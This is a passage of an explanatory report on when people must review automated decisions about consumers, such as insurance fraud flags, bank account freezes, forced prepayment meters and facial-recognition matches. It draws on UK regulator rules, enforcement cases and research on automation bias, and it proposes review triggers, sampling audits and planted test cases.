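Suspicion about one item need not delay the whole claim. If the customer with the stolen laptop also claims £150 for a broken front-door lock, the insurer can pay for the lock at once and keep asking about the laptop. If all 358 flagged customers in the example had a £150 undisputed item, the insurer would pay the 60 fraudsters £9,000 in total, or about £30 for each honest customer paid promptly. With the better detector, which flags only 40 honest customers, the cost would be £225 each, so part-payment is most valuable to insurers whose flags are least reliable.

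The policy often protects an insurer that pays for the lock and then finds that the laptop claim is fraudulent. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5955441*, the terms let the insurer, Protector, refuse an entire fraudulent claim and recover anything it had already paid. In practice, an insurer will seldom get £150 back from a dishonest customer, and it should treat that loss as a cost of protecting honest ones. It should also state in writing that the payment settles only the lock. U K Insurance accepted Mr K's whole claim and could not later rely on policy exclusions it had chosen not to check.

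### Letting the customer answer

Protector's case shows how little work it can take to resolve a suspicion of fraud. Miss H claimed for damage from a water leak and sent in a builder's quotes, which she had copied into a new document because the originals displayed badly. Protector paid for her flooring but rejected the rest of the claim as fraudulent because she had created the documents herself. She sent the builder's contact details and screenshots of her messages with him. The ombudsman saw no sign that Protector had contacted the builder, and Protector did not seem to dispute that her figures matched the originals.

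The ombudsman ruled in early 2026 that Protector had been entitled to ask about the documents but had treated Miss H unfairly after she answered. The ombudsman awarded Miss H £500 and told Protector to reconsider the claim and remove any fraud markers. Before an insurer accuses a customer of fraud, a reviewer should be able to show how the customer answered the insurer's questions and what the insurer did to check those answers.

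The customer has to be able to answer the question. "Please explain the date on this receipt" is easier to respond to than 70 questions and a request for bank statements. HMRC later accepted answers by phone, which helped honest families but probably let some ineligible ones through. An insurer could accept a phone explanation for a small claim and ask for one relevant document for a large one.

### Who makes the finding

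As with other refusals, the person who decides whether a customer was dishonest should gain nothing from finding fraud. HMRC tracked the losses it prevented and the share of cases that proved incorrect, but did not directly measure how it treated claimants. It also expected the scheme to return £14 for every £1 spent, a ratio that leaves out the harm to eligible families. An internal audit found that staff had concentrated on detecting fraud without properly considering claimants.

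An insurer can reward its investigators for thorough work and give the final decision to someone in another team. The insurer should judge that person by how many fraud accusations are upheld when challenged and how long honest customers wait. The decision-maker may still defer to the software or to the investigator.

If too few qualified people are available, the insurer should open fewer inquiries instead of dropping a check. HMRC restarted its scheme in March 2026 with a limit of 50 new cases a week and an internal check on every one.

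### The insurers' case for acting quickly

UK insurers detected £1.34 billion of fraudulent claims in 2025, up 14% in a year, according to trade association figures reported by LBC. The number of cases fell slightly to 93,900, so the average value per case rose to £14,300. The Insurance Fraud Register's operators estimate that fraud adds £50 to an honest customer's policy.

Insurers count fraud in different ways, and their figures include suspected cases. *Allianz UK flags sharp rise in insurance fraud* (Recamara, 2026) reports that Allianz UK identified more than 34,200 "suspected" cases in 2025. Aviva identified 18,400 "suspect" claims worth £233 million, which LBC called "bogus" in its headline, *Bogus insurance claims worth £233m detected by Aviva in 2025*. Few cases reach the shared register. Insurance Age's *IFB flags 17% increase in number of people being added* reports just over 5,000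 new entries in 12 months during the cost of living crisis.

The most common type of fraud in the 2025 figures was exaggerated loss, with 26,900 cases. Many of the customers involved will have suffered a real loss and inflated it. They are therefore harder to tell apart from honest people who misjudged what a carpet was worth, which is another reason to ask customers about a claim before accusing them of fraud.

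AI has made false evidence easier to produce. Aviva says it receives a growing number of claims with AI-generated images and manipulated documents, especially for cars. TechRadar's *Connected data is transforming the fight against fraud* reports that Zurich UK found 4,359 fake claims worth £109.3 million, and that AI was behind one in five of them. The one-in-five figure is uncertain because the article moves between AI that fraudsters use and AI that Zurich uses to catch them. Zurich's analytics identified claims worth about a sixth of the £109.3 million.

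Insurers need better checks on photographs and documents, but those checks will also flag honest people. Software that looks for altered documents could well have flagged Miss H's quotes. As convincing fakes become common, a reviewer will learn more by phoning the builder than by examining the file he supposedly sent.

A mistaken accusation may also reach more organisations in future. Insurance Business' *Aviva detects record £233 million in fraud* reports that the government, in its Fraud Strategy for 2026 to 2029, expects insurers to share more intelligence with banks, police and regulators. Sharing could expose organised fraud that no single insurer can see, but it also makes it more important for insurers to label a suspicion as a suspicion before they pass it on.

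The strongest argument against asking the customer first is that it tips off fraudsters. Someone who learns that the insurer doubts a receipt can forge a better one, and a criminal group can learn which claims get through. The insurer can reduce this risk by telling the customer which fact it questions but not how it detected the problem. It might ask where the customer bought the laptop without mentioning that its software found the same photograph in another claim. It can also contact the shop before it contacts the customer. For a suspected staged crash with several claimants, it may be reasonable to delay the questions for a few days, if a senior employee approves the delay and sets an end date.

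HMRC's experience suggests that advance warning does not have to ruin an investigation. Since March 2026 it has given people a month to prove their eligibility before suspending payments. Of about 650 cases closed by late July, almost half were ineligible, compared with 39% when it suspended payments first. HMRC had also improved its choice of cases, so the earlier warning does not explain the higher rate. Living in Britain is also harder to fake than a receipt, so an insurer that warns customers should expect to miss some frauds that HMRC would catch.

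## Bank accounts, energy supply and other consumer services

A bank that doubts a payment may have only seconds before the money leaves the account, whereas an insurer can usually hold a doubtful claim for a few days while someone asks questions. If the bank freezes the whole account, a monetary threshold does little to measure the harm, because the customer still owns the balance but cannot buy food with it. The bank has to grade the harm by what the customer can no longer do and how soon they will need to do it.

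### Freezing an account before anyone has looked

Banks use software to compare payments with a customer's usual habits and with known patterns of fraud and money laundering. Suppose a student who normally receives £300 a month receives £4,000 and tries to send it abroad within the hour. If the bank waited for an employee to read the alert, the money would probably be gone, so it is reasonable to stop the payment first and review it afterwards. But the ICO says that an automated freeze can be a significant decision, so the bank may still have to give the student the legal safeguards that apply to such decisions.

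The need for speed justifies stopping the £4,000 payment, but not necessarily freezing the rest of the account. If the software detects signs that a fraudster is tricking the customer, the bank can block that payment and leave the card working. The bank has a reason to freeze the whole account when it suspects that a criminal controls the account or that the customer is laundering money.

Suspected money laundering can lead to a much longer freeze. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, when a UK bank suspects that money comes from crime, it reports this to the National Crime Agency and normally needs the agency's consent to move the money. If the agency does not reply within seven working days, the bank may go ahead. If the agency refuses, the bank has to wait another 31 days, and a court can extend that period. Telling the customer about the report can be a criminal offence. An honest customer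 may therefore hear only that the bank is "reviewing" the account, which makes the freeze very hard to contest.

The bank cannot shorten these legal periods, but it can require an employee to decide within a set time of the software's alert whether there are grounds for suspicion.

### A deadline and money for food

A customer whose only account is frozen may be unable to buy dinner that day and may miss the rent a few days later. A suitable hard trigger would send every freeze to an employee at once, with a deadline of perhaps four hours. The deadline has to apply at weekends too. If reviewers work from nine to five on weekdays, nobody will look at an account frozen at 6pm on Friday until 9am on Monday, 63 hours later.

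Suppose 40% of frozen accounts belong to honest customers, these customers suffer 50 points of harm for each day without their account, and reviewers correctly identify 70% of them as honest. Reviewing an account on the first day instead of the tenth then avoids an average of 9 × 50 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 126 points of harm. The review takes the same time on either day, although the bank may have to pay more for evening and weekend staff.

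Some honest customers' accounts will stay frozen after the review because their payments look odd. These customers still need money for living expenses. The 2002 Act leaves some room for this by letting banks process transactions below a set value on a suspect account without asking the agency first. A bank could allow £30 a day in card payments from the start of the freeze, which would let an honest customer buy food and limit a criminal to £300 over ten days. This monetary limit would cap the bank's risk without determining who gets a review.

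### Closing an account

A bank has much less reason to let software close an account than to let it freeze one. If the account is already frozen, no money can leave while an employee considers the case. If it is not frozen, the bank evidently saw no emergency. A person should therefore approve every closure before the customer receives notice. The worst harm is having no account for receiving wages or paying bills, which may begin weeks after the notice, or immediately if the bank gives none.

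New legislation requires banks to give at least 90 days' notice before closing an account and to explain why, according to GB News' *Debanking skyrockets to record high as nearly 500,000 accounts shut down*. It covers only accounts opened after 28 April 2026, and it has exemptions so that banks can comply with financial crime law. A customer whose bank suspects money laundering may therefore get neither the notice nor the explanation.

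Today in the Markets reports that the ombudsman received almost 3,900 complaints about account closures in the year to 5 April 2024, up 44% on the year before. It ruled for the customer in 36% of cases, compared with less than 30% over the previous three years. These figures include closures decided by staff as well as by software. Few customers take a closure to the ombudsman, so we cannot infer from the 36% how many of the other closures were wrong, just as we cannot infer a health insurer's overall error rate from successful appeals.

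The ombudsman's totals for current accounts are much larger, but they cover every kind of complaint. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* gives 32,900 complaints about current accounts for 2025/26, compared with 13,400 about car and motorcycle insurance.

In one of the Financial Ombudsman Service's case studies, a bank closed the account of a customer called Geraldine when it meant to close her twin sister's. Twins share a date of birth and often a surname, so software that matches records could easily make the same mistake. An employee who checked the account number and first name before the closure would probably catch it.

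### Refunds for people tricked into a bank transfer

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a fraudster tricks someone into sending money by bank transfer. UK payment firms have had to reimburse most victims since 7 October 2024. *APP scam reimbursement* (Yurday, 2026) describes an £85,000 limit on refunds and a £100 excess.

A firm can also refuse a refund if it shows that the customer was grossly negligent in failing to meet the "consumer standard of caution". According to the Payment Systems Regulator (2023), this standard covers only whether the customer took notice of warnings, reported the scam promptly, answered the firm's questions and cooperated over a report to the police.

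Under the Payment Systems Regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception* (2023), a firm may not refuse a refund on the grounds of gross negligence if the customer's vulnerability made it materially harder for them to guard against the fraud. Bird & Bird's *New rules for reimbursement on authorised push payment fraud* explains that the firm cannot deduct the excess from these customers' refunds either. The £85,000 limit on refunds still applies to them.

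The exemption from the excess matters most when the loss is small. With a £100 excess, someone who loses £120 gets back £20, while someone who loses £8,000 gets back £7,900. If the size of the loss triggered review, software would decide the £120 claim without human review, even though the customer would lose five-sixths of the money to the excess.

A vulnerability marker is not enough to decide these cases. HSF Kramer's *APP fraud and vulnerable customers* (2023) recounts that the regulator said the protection is "not a blanket exception" for everyone with a characteristic of vulnerability. Suppose a recently widowed man pays a fraudster who poses as the solicitor handling his wife's estate. His bereavement very likely made him easier to deceive. If he buys a fake concert ticket a year later, the connection to his bereavement is weaker. Somebody has to ask what happened, and the customer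 may never have told the bank about the bereavement.

Software can approve a full refund, but a person should consider the case before the firm deducts an excess or refuses. The excess is optional, so a firm that finds these reviews too expensive for small claims can waive it. Firms have five business days to pay a refund, according to Bird & Bird, though they can pause this period in some circumstances. Five days is too long for someone who sent the fraudster their rent, so the claim form should ask whether the customer has enough money for the week, and the firm should handle the claims of those who don't first.

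Customers dispute many of these decisions. MoneyAge's *31,300 complaints sent to Ombudsman in 2025* reports that about 20,000 of that year's complaints about fraud and scams concerned payments the customer had authorised. Eastern Eye's *Monzo wrongly rejected over 1,000 fraud complaints last year, data suggests* reports that in one year the ombudsman overturned decisions by Monzo, a digital bank, in 34% of 3,372 fraud cases. The customers who won had to wait for the bank's refusal and then for the ombudsman's decision.

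### Prepayment meters fitted by force

A prepayment meter supplies gas or electricity only while the customer has credit. In Britain, an energy supplier that wants to recover a debt can impose one without the customer's consent, either by entering the home under a warrant or by switching a smart meter to prepayment remotely. The remote switch is easier to automate because nobody has to visit.

The worst harm can begin within hours of the credit running out, when the heating or medical equipment stops. The industry calls losing supply this way "self-disconnection", although many customers have no choice about it. The charity Citizens Advice says many of those affected went without heat in midwinter because they could not afford to top up.

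Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, investigated five years of prepayment meter installations by British Gas. Ofgem's *Decision to close investigation into British Gas prepayment meter practices* (2026) describes an audit by PwC, which examined a random sample of 383 of 202,617 cases. In 40 of them (10.4%), British Gas had put or kept a customer on a prepayment meter when this was not "safe and reasonably practicable", the legal test. Ofgem considers it reasonable to extrapolate from the sample, which would mean that about 21,000 customers were affected, or between roughly 15,000 and 27,000 after allowing for sampling error.

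Another finding was that British Gas went ahead with warrants in 23 of the sampled cases despite risk markers and without an adequate risk assessment. Nothing in the company's process forced anyone to stop and consider the markers. A marker works as a trigger only if it blocks the next step until a person has dealt with it.

British Gas also set default limits on how much emergency credit vulnerable customers could have and how often. Its call handlers enforced these limits instead of considering each customer's circumstances. They could escalate a case, but the guidance on when to do so was unclear. The limits had the same weakness as a monetary threshold, since customers spoke to a person who had to follow the limit.

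British Gas accepted that it had fallen short. It agreed to pay £20 million into a redress fund and write off up to £70 million of vulnerable customers' debt, according to Ofgem. It has installed no meters under warrant since February 2023. Eight other suppliers provided a combined £73.6 million in compensation, debt write-offs and hardship payments after a separate review.

### How a list of protected households works

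Ofgem tightened the rules on forced prepayment meters in September 2023. Ofgem's *Involuntary Prepayment Meter (PPM)* (2023) divides households with particular needs into those on which a supplier must never force a prepayment meter and those it must assess further. The rules cover switching a meter to prepayment mode remotely as well as installing a prepayment meter under a warrant.

| Who lives in the household | May the supplier impose a meter? |
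|---|---|
| Someone who needs a continuous supply for health reasons, such as a ventilator, an alarm or a medically necessary warm home | No |
| Someone with a severe, chronic or terminal illness, such as cancer or organ failure | No |
| Someone over 75 with no support in the house | No |
| A child under two | No |
| Nobody who can reach, operate or top up the meter | No |
| A child aged from two to five | Only after further assessment |
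| Someone with another serious condition, such as Parkinson's disease, dementia or clinical depression | Only after further assessment |
| Someone in a temporary situation, such as pregnancy or bereavement | Only after further assessment |

The first five rows are stricter than an ordinary hard trigger. If a baby lives in the house, the supplier must stop, whether the debt is £250 or £25,000, and no employee can approve the installation. The last three rows are closer to the triggers an insurer might use, because one fact is enough to require a person to review the case. If that person concludes that the household would often go without energy and suffer significant harm, the supplier again cannot go ahead with the installation.

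The rules also include a monetary threshold, which protects people with small debts. A supplier may not start the process until the customer has owed at least £200 per fuel for three months. Even then, the supplier must first carry out checks, including at least ten attempts to contact the customer, a welfare visit to the home, and an assessment by people outside the debt recovery and installation teams. Under Ofgem's rules, the supplier must still consider harm however large the debt is, whereas an insurer's £5,000 threshold determines which claims a person reviews.

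A list like this is easy to apply and audit, but its cut-offs will be somewhat arbitrary. Suppliers objected to the use of age, which is indeed a poor proxy for vulnerability, since the list protects a wealthy 78-year-old who lives alone but leaves a penniless 40-year-old to the general assessment. Ofgem replied that older people are more likely to have serious long-term conditions and that some struggle to operate the meters. For babies, it argued that the effects of a cold home could last into adulthood. Ofgem estimated that the rules would add £4 to £16 a year per household in unpaid debts, but called the estimate very uncertain. The harm is so severe that protecting some people who do not need it seems acceptable.

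The bigger weakness is that a supplier can apply the list only to people it knows about. If nobody responds to the ten contact attempts or answers the door, the supplier may install the meter after trying to assess the household without them. The rules partly make up for this by requiring the supplier to put £30 of repayable credit on each new meter and make its first attempt to contact the customer within three days. The credit delays the harm until someone has had a chance to discover, for example, that the customer depends on a dialysis machine. The supplier must also contact customers at least once a year to check that the meter is still suitable, because a household's circumstances can change, for example when a baby is born.

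Ofgem has allowed a few suppliers to resume forced installations as a last resort. The first three were EDF, Octopus and Scottish Power, which must regularly send Ofgem data.

### Ofgem's guidance on AI

Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026), published in May, is much less specific. It sets out good practice for a wide audience and leaves the binding rules to existing law and suppliers' licences. Suppliers should match their controls to the likelihood and severity of harm to consumers, the energy system and the market. They should have human oversight from the earliest stage and allow for staff trusting the software too much or too little. Users should have a way to escalate an AI decision that looks wrong, biased or opaque.

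The guidance does not list the decisions that a person must make, so each supplier has to work them out for itself. For emergency credit, a supplier could apply the same rule as for insurance refusals. Software could grant a request immediately, at any hour, but only an employee with the power to exceed the usual limit could refuse one. Since a customer may have no heating while they wait, the software should grant a small amount whenever no employee is available.

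Ofgem suggests that AI could help find customers who need support, but warns that the data used to train it may poorly represent people who are excluded from digital services. Software could therefore miss the customers who are least likely to contact their supplier online. A welfare visit costs far more than a computer search, but a visitor can see signs that a customer needs support, such as an oxygen machine.

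### Shoppers wrongly identified as thieves

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition software that alerted store employees when it matched a customer to someone the company had judged likely to shoplift. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, alleged that the software produced thousands of false matches. According to State AG Report, employees then banned innocent customers from stores, publicly accused them of past crimes, or detained or searched them. The FTC said that Black, Asian and Latino customers and women suffered most.

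VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years* reports that Rite Aid had added tens of thousands of low-quality pictures to its facial recognition system, from sources such as security footage and social media. The software sometimes matched a customer to a suspect from thousands of miles away. A simple distance check could have removed some of these alerts before any employee saw them.

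In every store, the output of Rite Aid's facial recognition software went through an employee before it affected a customer, but this did not prevent the harm. Compliance Chief 360's *FTC Bans Rite Aid from Using Facial Recognition for Five Years* describes the FTC's allegation that Rite Aid failed to train staff adequately or warn them about false matches. A later version of the system let employees report a "bad match", and company policy required them to, but Rite Aid did not make sure they did.

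Rite Aid settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The company said it had run only a pilot in a limited number of stores and had stopped more than three years earlier. But the FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023) refers to hundreds of stores. The FTC's *Stipulated Order* (2023) also resolved a charge that Rite Aid had broken an earlier order on data security.

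The settlement barred Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. The company must set up a programme to monitor the risks if it later wants to use such systems for certain purposes, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid settles FTC allegations regarding use of facial recognition technology*. The FTC lists further duties, such as giving customers clear notice of the technology, deleting biometric information within five years, and having the chief executive certify compliance every year.

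A false match can lead to a public accusation within minutes, and an apology cannot undo it. A suitable hard trigger would stop staff from approaching anyone because of a match until a trained person had compared the two pictures. Even a correct match shows only that the shop once suspected this customer. The shop can reasonably watch them, but it should act on what they do during the visit, because if waiting turns out to be a mistake, it loses only some stock.

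Online platforms usually have more time. A marketplace that suspects a seller of fraud can hide the doubtful listing and leave the rest of the account open until an employee has reviewed the case. But it should treat a suspension that cuts off someone's income as urgently as a bank treats an account freeze, since the person may need the money that week.

### How these services compare with insurance

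A person making an insurance claim is waiting for money, so a review before the decision can harm them by delaying payment. A customer facing an account closure or a prepayment meter still has the service, and the firm can leave it in place until the review is over, so a slow review mainly hurts the firm. A bank freeze is the exception, because the customer loses access before the review and every hour of delay adds to the harm.

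| Decision | Worst harm | How soon it can begin | Can the firm undo it? | When a person must review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a heating claim | Illness in a cold home | Within days | It can pay later, but cannot undo the illness | Before the refusal, at the front of the queue |
| Refusing a jewellery claim | Loss of savings | Over months | Mostly, by paying later | Before the refusal |
| Freezing a bank account | No money for food or rent | The same day | It can restore access, but not a lost home | Within hours of the freeze |
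| Closing a bank account | Nowhere to receive wages or pay bills from | After the notice period, or at once without notice | Partly, by reopening the account | Before the notice goes out |
| Refusing a scam refund | Debt or missed rent | Within days | Mostly, by paying later with compensation | Before the refusal or deduction, within five business days |
| Imposing a prepayment meter | No heating or medical equipment | Within hours of the credit running out | It can switch the meter back, but cannot undo the illness | Before the installation or remote switch |
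| Acting on a face match in a shop | Public accusation, search or detention | Within minutes | No | Before anyone approaches the customer |

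## Checking that the reviews work and the triggers catch the right cases

The allegations against Rite Aid show why having a person in the process is weak evidence that the process works. A firm needs to know whether its reviewers correct mistakes and what happens in cases that don't trigger a review.

### What makes a review meaningful

In the UK, a human review takes a decision outside Articles 22A to 22D only if the review is meaningful. The ICO's draft guidance gives a non-exhaustive list of five criteria for this, which the reviewer should apply to every decision about a person.

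| The reviewer should | Refusing the boiler claim: a review that passes | A review that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome | The reviewer opens the claim before the letter goes out | The reviewer reads the claim the following week |
| Be able to influence the outcome | The letter follows the reviewer's decision | The system sends the refusal whatever the reviewer enters |
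| Have discretion and authority to alter the decision | The reviewer can pay the £200 | The reviewer can refuse alone but needs a manager's permission to pay |
| Understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | The reviewer knows that the software often misreads old service records | The reviewer sees "neglect: 87%" and has had no training |
| Take the relevant data into account | The reviewer looks at the photographs, the service history and the customer's account | The reviewer reads only the software's summary |

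The ICO gives an example of what counts as human review: a clocking-in system flags an employee who keeps arriving late, and a manager looks at the data before deciding whether to issue a warning. Spot checks don't count because they skip most decisions.

An insurer can show that its reviewers have authority and training with a job description and a course certificate. It is harder to show that somebody considered the data on a particular claim, and many firms seem to overestimate how much their staff do. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers reports that the ICO's main finding was that many employers with automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. The ICO's assessment of its draft guidance also mentions evidence that organisations are inconsistent about meaningful human involvement.

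### Do reviewers defer to the software?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argued that human oversight does not protect people from harmful algorithms, so a policy that requires it gives a false sense of security. Agencies can then adopt flawed software and avoid responsibility for the results. Green was writing about governments, but an insurer could also treat its reviewers as a reason not to test its software.

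His argument depends on how well people review the decisions. Researchers call the main weakness automation bias, a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they already thought well of AI.

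Professionals may be less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four studies without it tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine studies with it used paid online workers, who were trying to finish many tasks quickly and had no stake in the answer. Where researchers found automation bias among experts doing realistic tasks, it was much weaker. Thirteen studies are not many, however. An insurer's claims handlers are experts, but if the insurer pays them by the number of claims they clear, they have the same reason to hurry as the online workers.

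People may also follow advice selectively, when it agrees with what they already believe. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, looked for this among 1,345 civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and did not find it. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal.

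*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent study of professionals, suggests the opposite of automation bias. The researchers recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants, either for a loan or for a job adding up numbers. The applicants were real people who had already done the sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, so the researchers knew how each choice would turn out.

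About a third of the participants had no software, another third had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and the rest had a "fair" AI that ignored both. Even when the software strongly favored one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

| Average result | No software | With the generic AI | If they had always followed the generic AI |
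|---|---|---|---|
| Loan: amount repaid per 100 lent | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Job: sums completed in five minutes | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 |

These participants overruled the software constantly and gained nothing by it. The table may exaggerate the software's lead, since the researchers did not test the software on a separate group of applicants. The participants also saw only the facts that the software used, such as age, income and an interview score. An insurance reviewer can phone the customer or read the engineer's report, so has a better chance of noticing something the software missed.

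The reviewers did not prevent discrimination either. The generic AI favoured Germans, and participants who used it chose fewer Italians. The effect on gender is less certain. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter paper on the experiment, reports that the generic AI turned a preference for women into a bias against them, while one passage of the full report describes only a smaller bias against men. The researchers had told participants that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, but participants were still no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. A warning on the reviewer's screen may therefore have little effect.

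An insurer also cannot rely on its staff to report how much they follow the AI. Study participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it than other participants.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The participants in these experiments had to look at each case, but the process at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, gave doctors almost nothing to review.

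The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined PXDX, a Cigna system that checks whether a claim is for a test or treatment that the company accepts for the patient's diagnosis. If it is not, the software marks the claim for refusal and a company doctor signs the refusal. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

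The figure comes from internal Cigna documents. One was a spreadsheet of how many PXDX cases each doctor had handled, and former Cigna doctors said these numbers were refusals. One doctor had 121,000 in two months. Former employees said doctors signed in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said it took ten seconds to do 50. The 300,000 refusals would take 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each, which is nearly 80 doctors working full time for the two months.

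Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to pay for routine screenings faster, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It declined to elaborate and did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they do not stop anyone from receiving care. That distinction is fair, but a patient whose claim is denied still gets the bill. The Hospitalist describes a lawsuit in which two Cigna members allege that the company broke California's rule requiring a thorough, fair and objective review.

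A firm that speeds up its reviews to save money can end up refusing more people. Having a nurse and then a doctor review a claim before refusing it could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. PXDX made refusals almost free. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a nerve test without review and considered adding the test to the list. It estimated that doing so would lead it to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim.

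Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, defended it by saying that it found claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and that reviewing each one by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. He may be right about most of the claims, but Cigna could not have learned from these reviews which refusals were wrong, because the doctors did not look at the claims.

### Making reviewers look

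Experiments fairly directly support having reviewers decide before they see the software's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tests whether AI models trust other software too much, but it also summarises earlier research on people and reports that deciding first reduces over-reliance.

If an insurer sends its reviewers only proposed refusals, they know what the software decided as soon as a claim arrives. The insurer can hide the decision by mixing in copies of claims it has already paid, which delays no payments. Reviewing 200 extra claims at £20 each would cost £4,000. If a reviewer wants to refuse many of the paid claims too, this shows that the reviewer expects to refuse whatever appears on the screen.

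The reviewer should have at least the original evidence, not only a summary. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations from software can make people rely on it too much, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the software's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. For example, "No service record after March 2023" is easier to check than "The customer neglected the boiler", especially if the reviewer can open the records from the same screen and phone the customer to ask for a missing one.

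The evidence for caseload limits is indirect. People correct fewer mistakes when correcting them takes effort, and a tired reviewer with a long queue can make less effort. If a proper review takes ten minutes, someone with seven working hours can do at most 42 in a day, so an insurer that finds a reviewer completing 200 should ask how. A minimum time on each claim is less useful, because a reviewer can open the claim and do something else until the time is up. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had cleared, but an insurer that wants careful reviews should not rank its staff by speed.

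**Recorded reasons.** Many systems ask reviewers to give a reason only when they disagree with the software, which makes agreeing easier. The experiment with 2,784 people suggests that this would leave more mistakes uncorrected. An insurer should ask for one sentence either way, such as "Refused: engineer found the leak began before the policy started." The insurer also needs this record so that it can show the ICO how a person was involved. There is little direct evidence that writing a reason improves the decision, and staff may soon paste in the same sentence every time, so someone has to read a few of the recorded reasons.

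In follow-up interviews, the bankers and recruiters in the European study asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the software and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Gaudeul and colleagues also found that the 13 interviewees tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. An insurer that wants reviewers to overturn wrong refusals has to tell them so and then not complain about the cost.

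### Searching the cases that nobody reviewed

*Trusting the Tool* distinguishes following wrong advice from missing a problem that the software never flagged. Better reviews help only with the first kind of mistake. In the earlier example, the insurer reviewed 500 of its 10,000 claims. To learn about the other 9,500, it needs someone to decide a random sample of them from scratch.

Suppose it samples 300 and finds no mistakes. If the software got 1% of the 9,500 claims wrong, the chance of such a clean sample would be

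(1 − 0.01)^300 = 0.049

or about one in 20. A result that happens one time in 20 is not rare enough to rule out, so the true rate could still be about 1%, which is 95 people. A handy approximation for the highest plausible error rate after a clean sample is 3 divided by the number of claims checked.

| Claims checked, all correct | The true error rate could still be about | People affected out of 9,500 | Cost at £20 a check |
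|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 280 | £2,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 95 | £6,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 28 | £20,000 |

The calculation assumes that the checkers notice every mistake. If they notice only 70%, as the reviewers in the example do, finding no mistakes in a sample of 300 is consistent with mistakes affecting about 135 people. It is worth using the most experienced staff for these checks and not telling them what the software decided.

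A sample with no mistakes would still be good news for this insurer. On the earlier figures, the software gets about 280 of the unreviewed claims wrong, so 300 checks should find about nine mistakes. Each one represents roughly 32 customers whose unreviewed claims were decided wrongly. The insurer should look for the cause of each mistake and search the other claims for the same problem.

A purely random sample would include few unusual claims. Only about 16 of the 300 would come from the 500 large claims, too few to judge how the software handles them. The insurer could instead check 100 large claims and 200 others, then weight the results by the size of each group when it estimates the overall rate. It should check payments and delays as well as refusals, because paying £120 on a £200 boiler claim is also a mistake.

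Since the checks take place after the decision, they delay nobody. But they only test the trigger and do not count as meaningful reviews.

### What an overturn rate can tell you

The overturn rate is the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers change. It is the first number most managers will ask for, and it is easy to misread. Ignoring right decisions that reviewers spoil, it equals the software's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers correct. Two very different insurers can therefore have the same overturn rate:

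| 2,000 proposed refusals | Good software, careful reviewers | Poor software, idle reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals that are wrong | 40 (2%) | 360 (18%) |
| Share that reviewers correct | 90% | 10% |
| Refusals overturned | 36 (1.8%) | 36 (1.8%) |
| Wrong refusals that reach customers | 4 | 324 |

The same difficulty arises in research. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often people agree with the AI's recommendations. Frequent agreement could reflect either trust in the AI or good judgement, but the experiment also measured participants' accuracy. An insurer usually can't measure accuracy because it doesn't know the right answer to most claims.

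The insurer can solve this problem by planting test cases. It takes old claims whose correct outcome it knows, such as refusals that an ombudsman later reversed, changes the names and dates, and puts them in the queue as ordinary proposed refusals. Careful reviewers would catch about 45 of 50 planted mistakes, and the idle ones about five. The insurer can then estimate the software's error rate by dividing the overturn rate by the share of planted mistakes caught. For the careful team, this is 1.8% ÷ 0.9 = 2%.

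Fifty cases give only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 35 of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 56% to 81%. The test should also include correct refusals, or a reviewer who overturns everything would get a perfect score. Staff should know that the insurer plants cases but not which ones, and the system must not send letters or payments for them. Cases that an ombudsman has reversed may be harder than average, so the insurer should add some ordinary mistakes that its random checks have found.

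A high overturn rate is just as ambiguous. It may mean that the trigger is good at finding mistakes, that the software has got worse, or that customers are sending in new evidence. The participants in the European experiment would have had a very high overturn rate, but did no better than people without software.

### Complaints and outside reviewers

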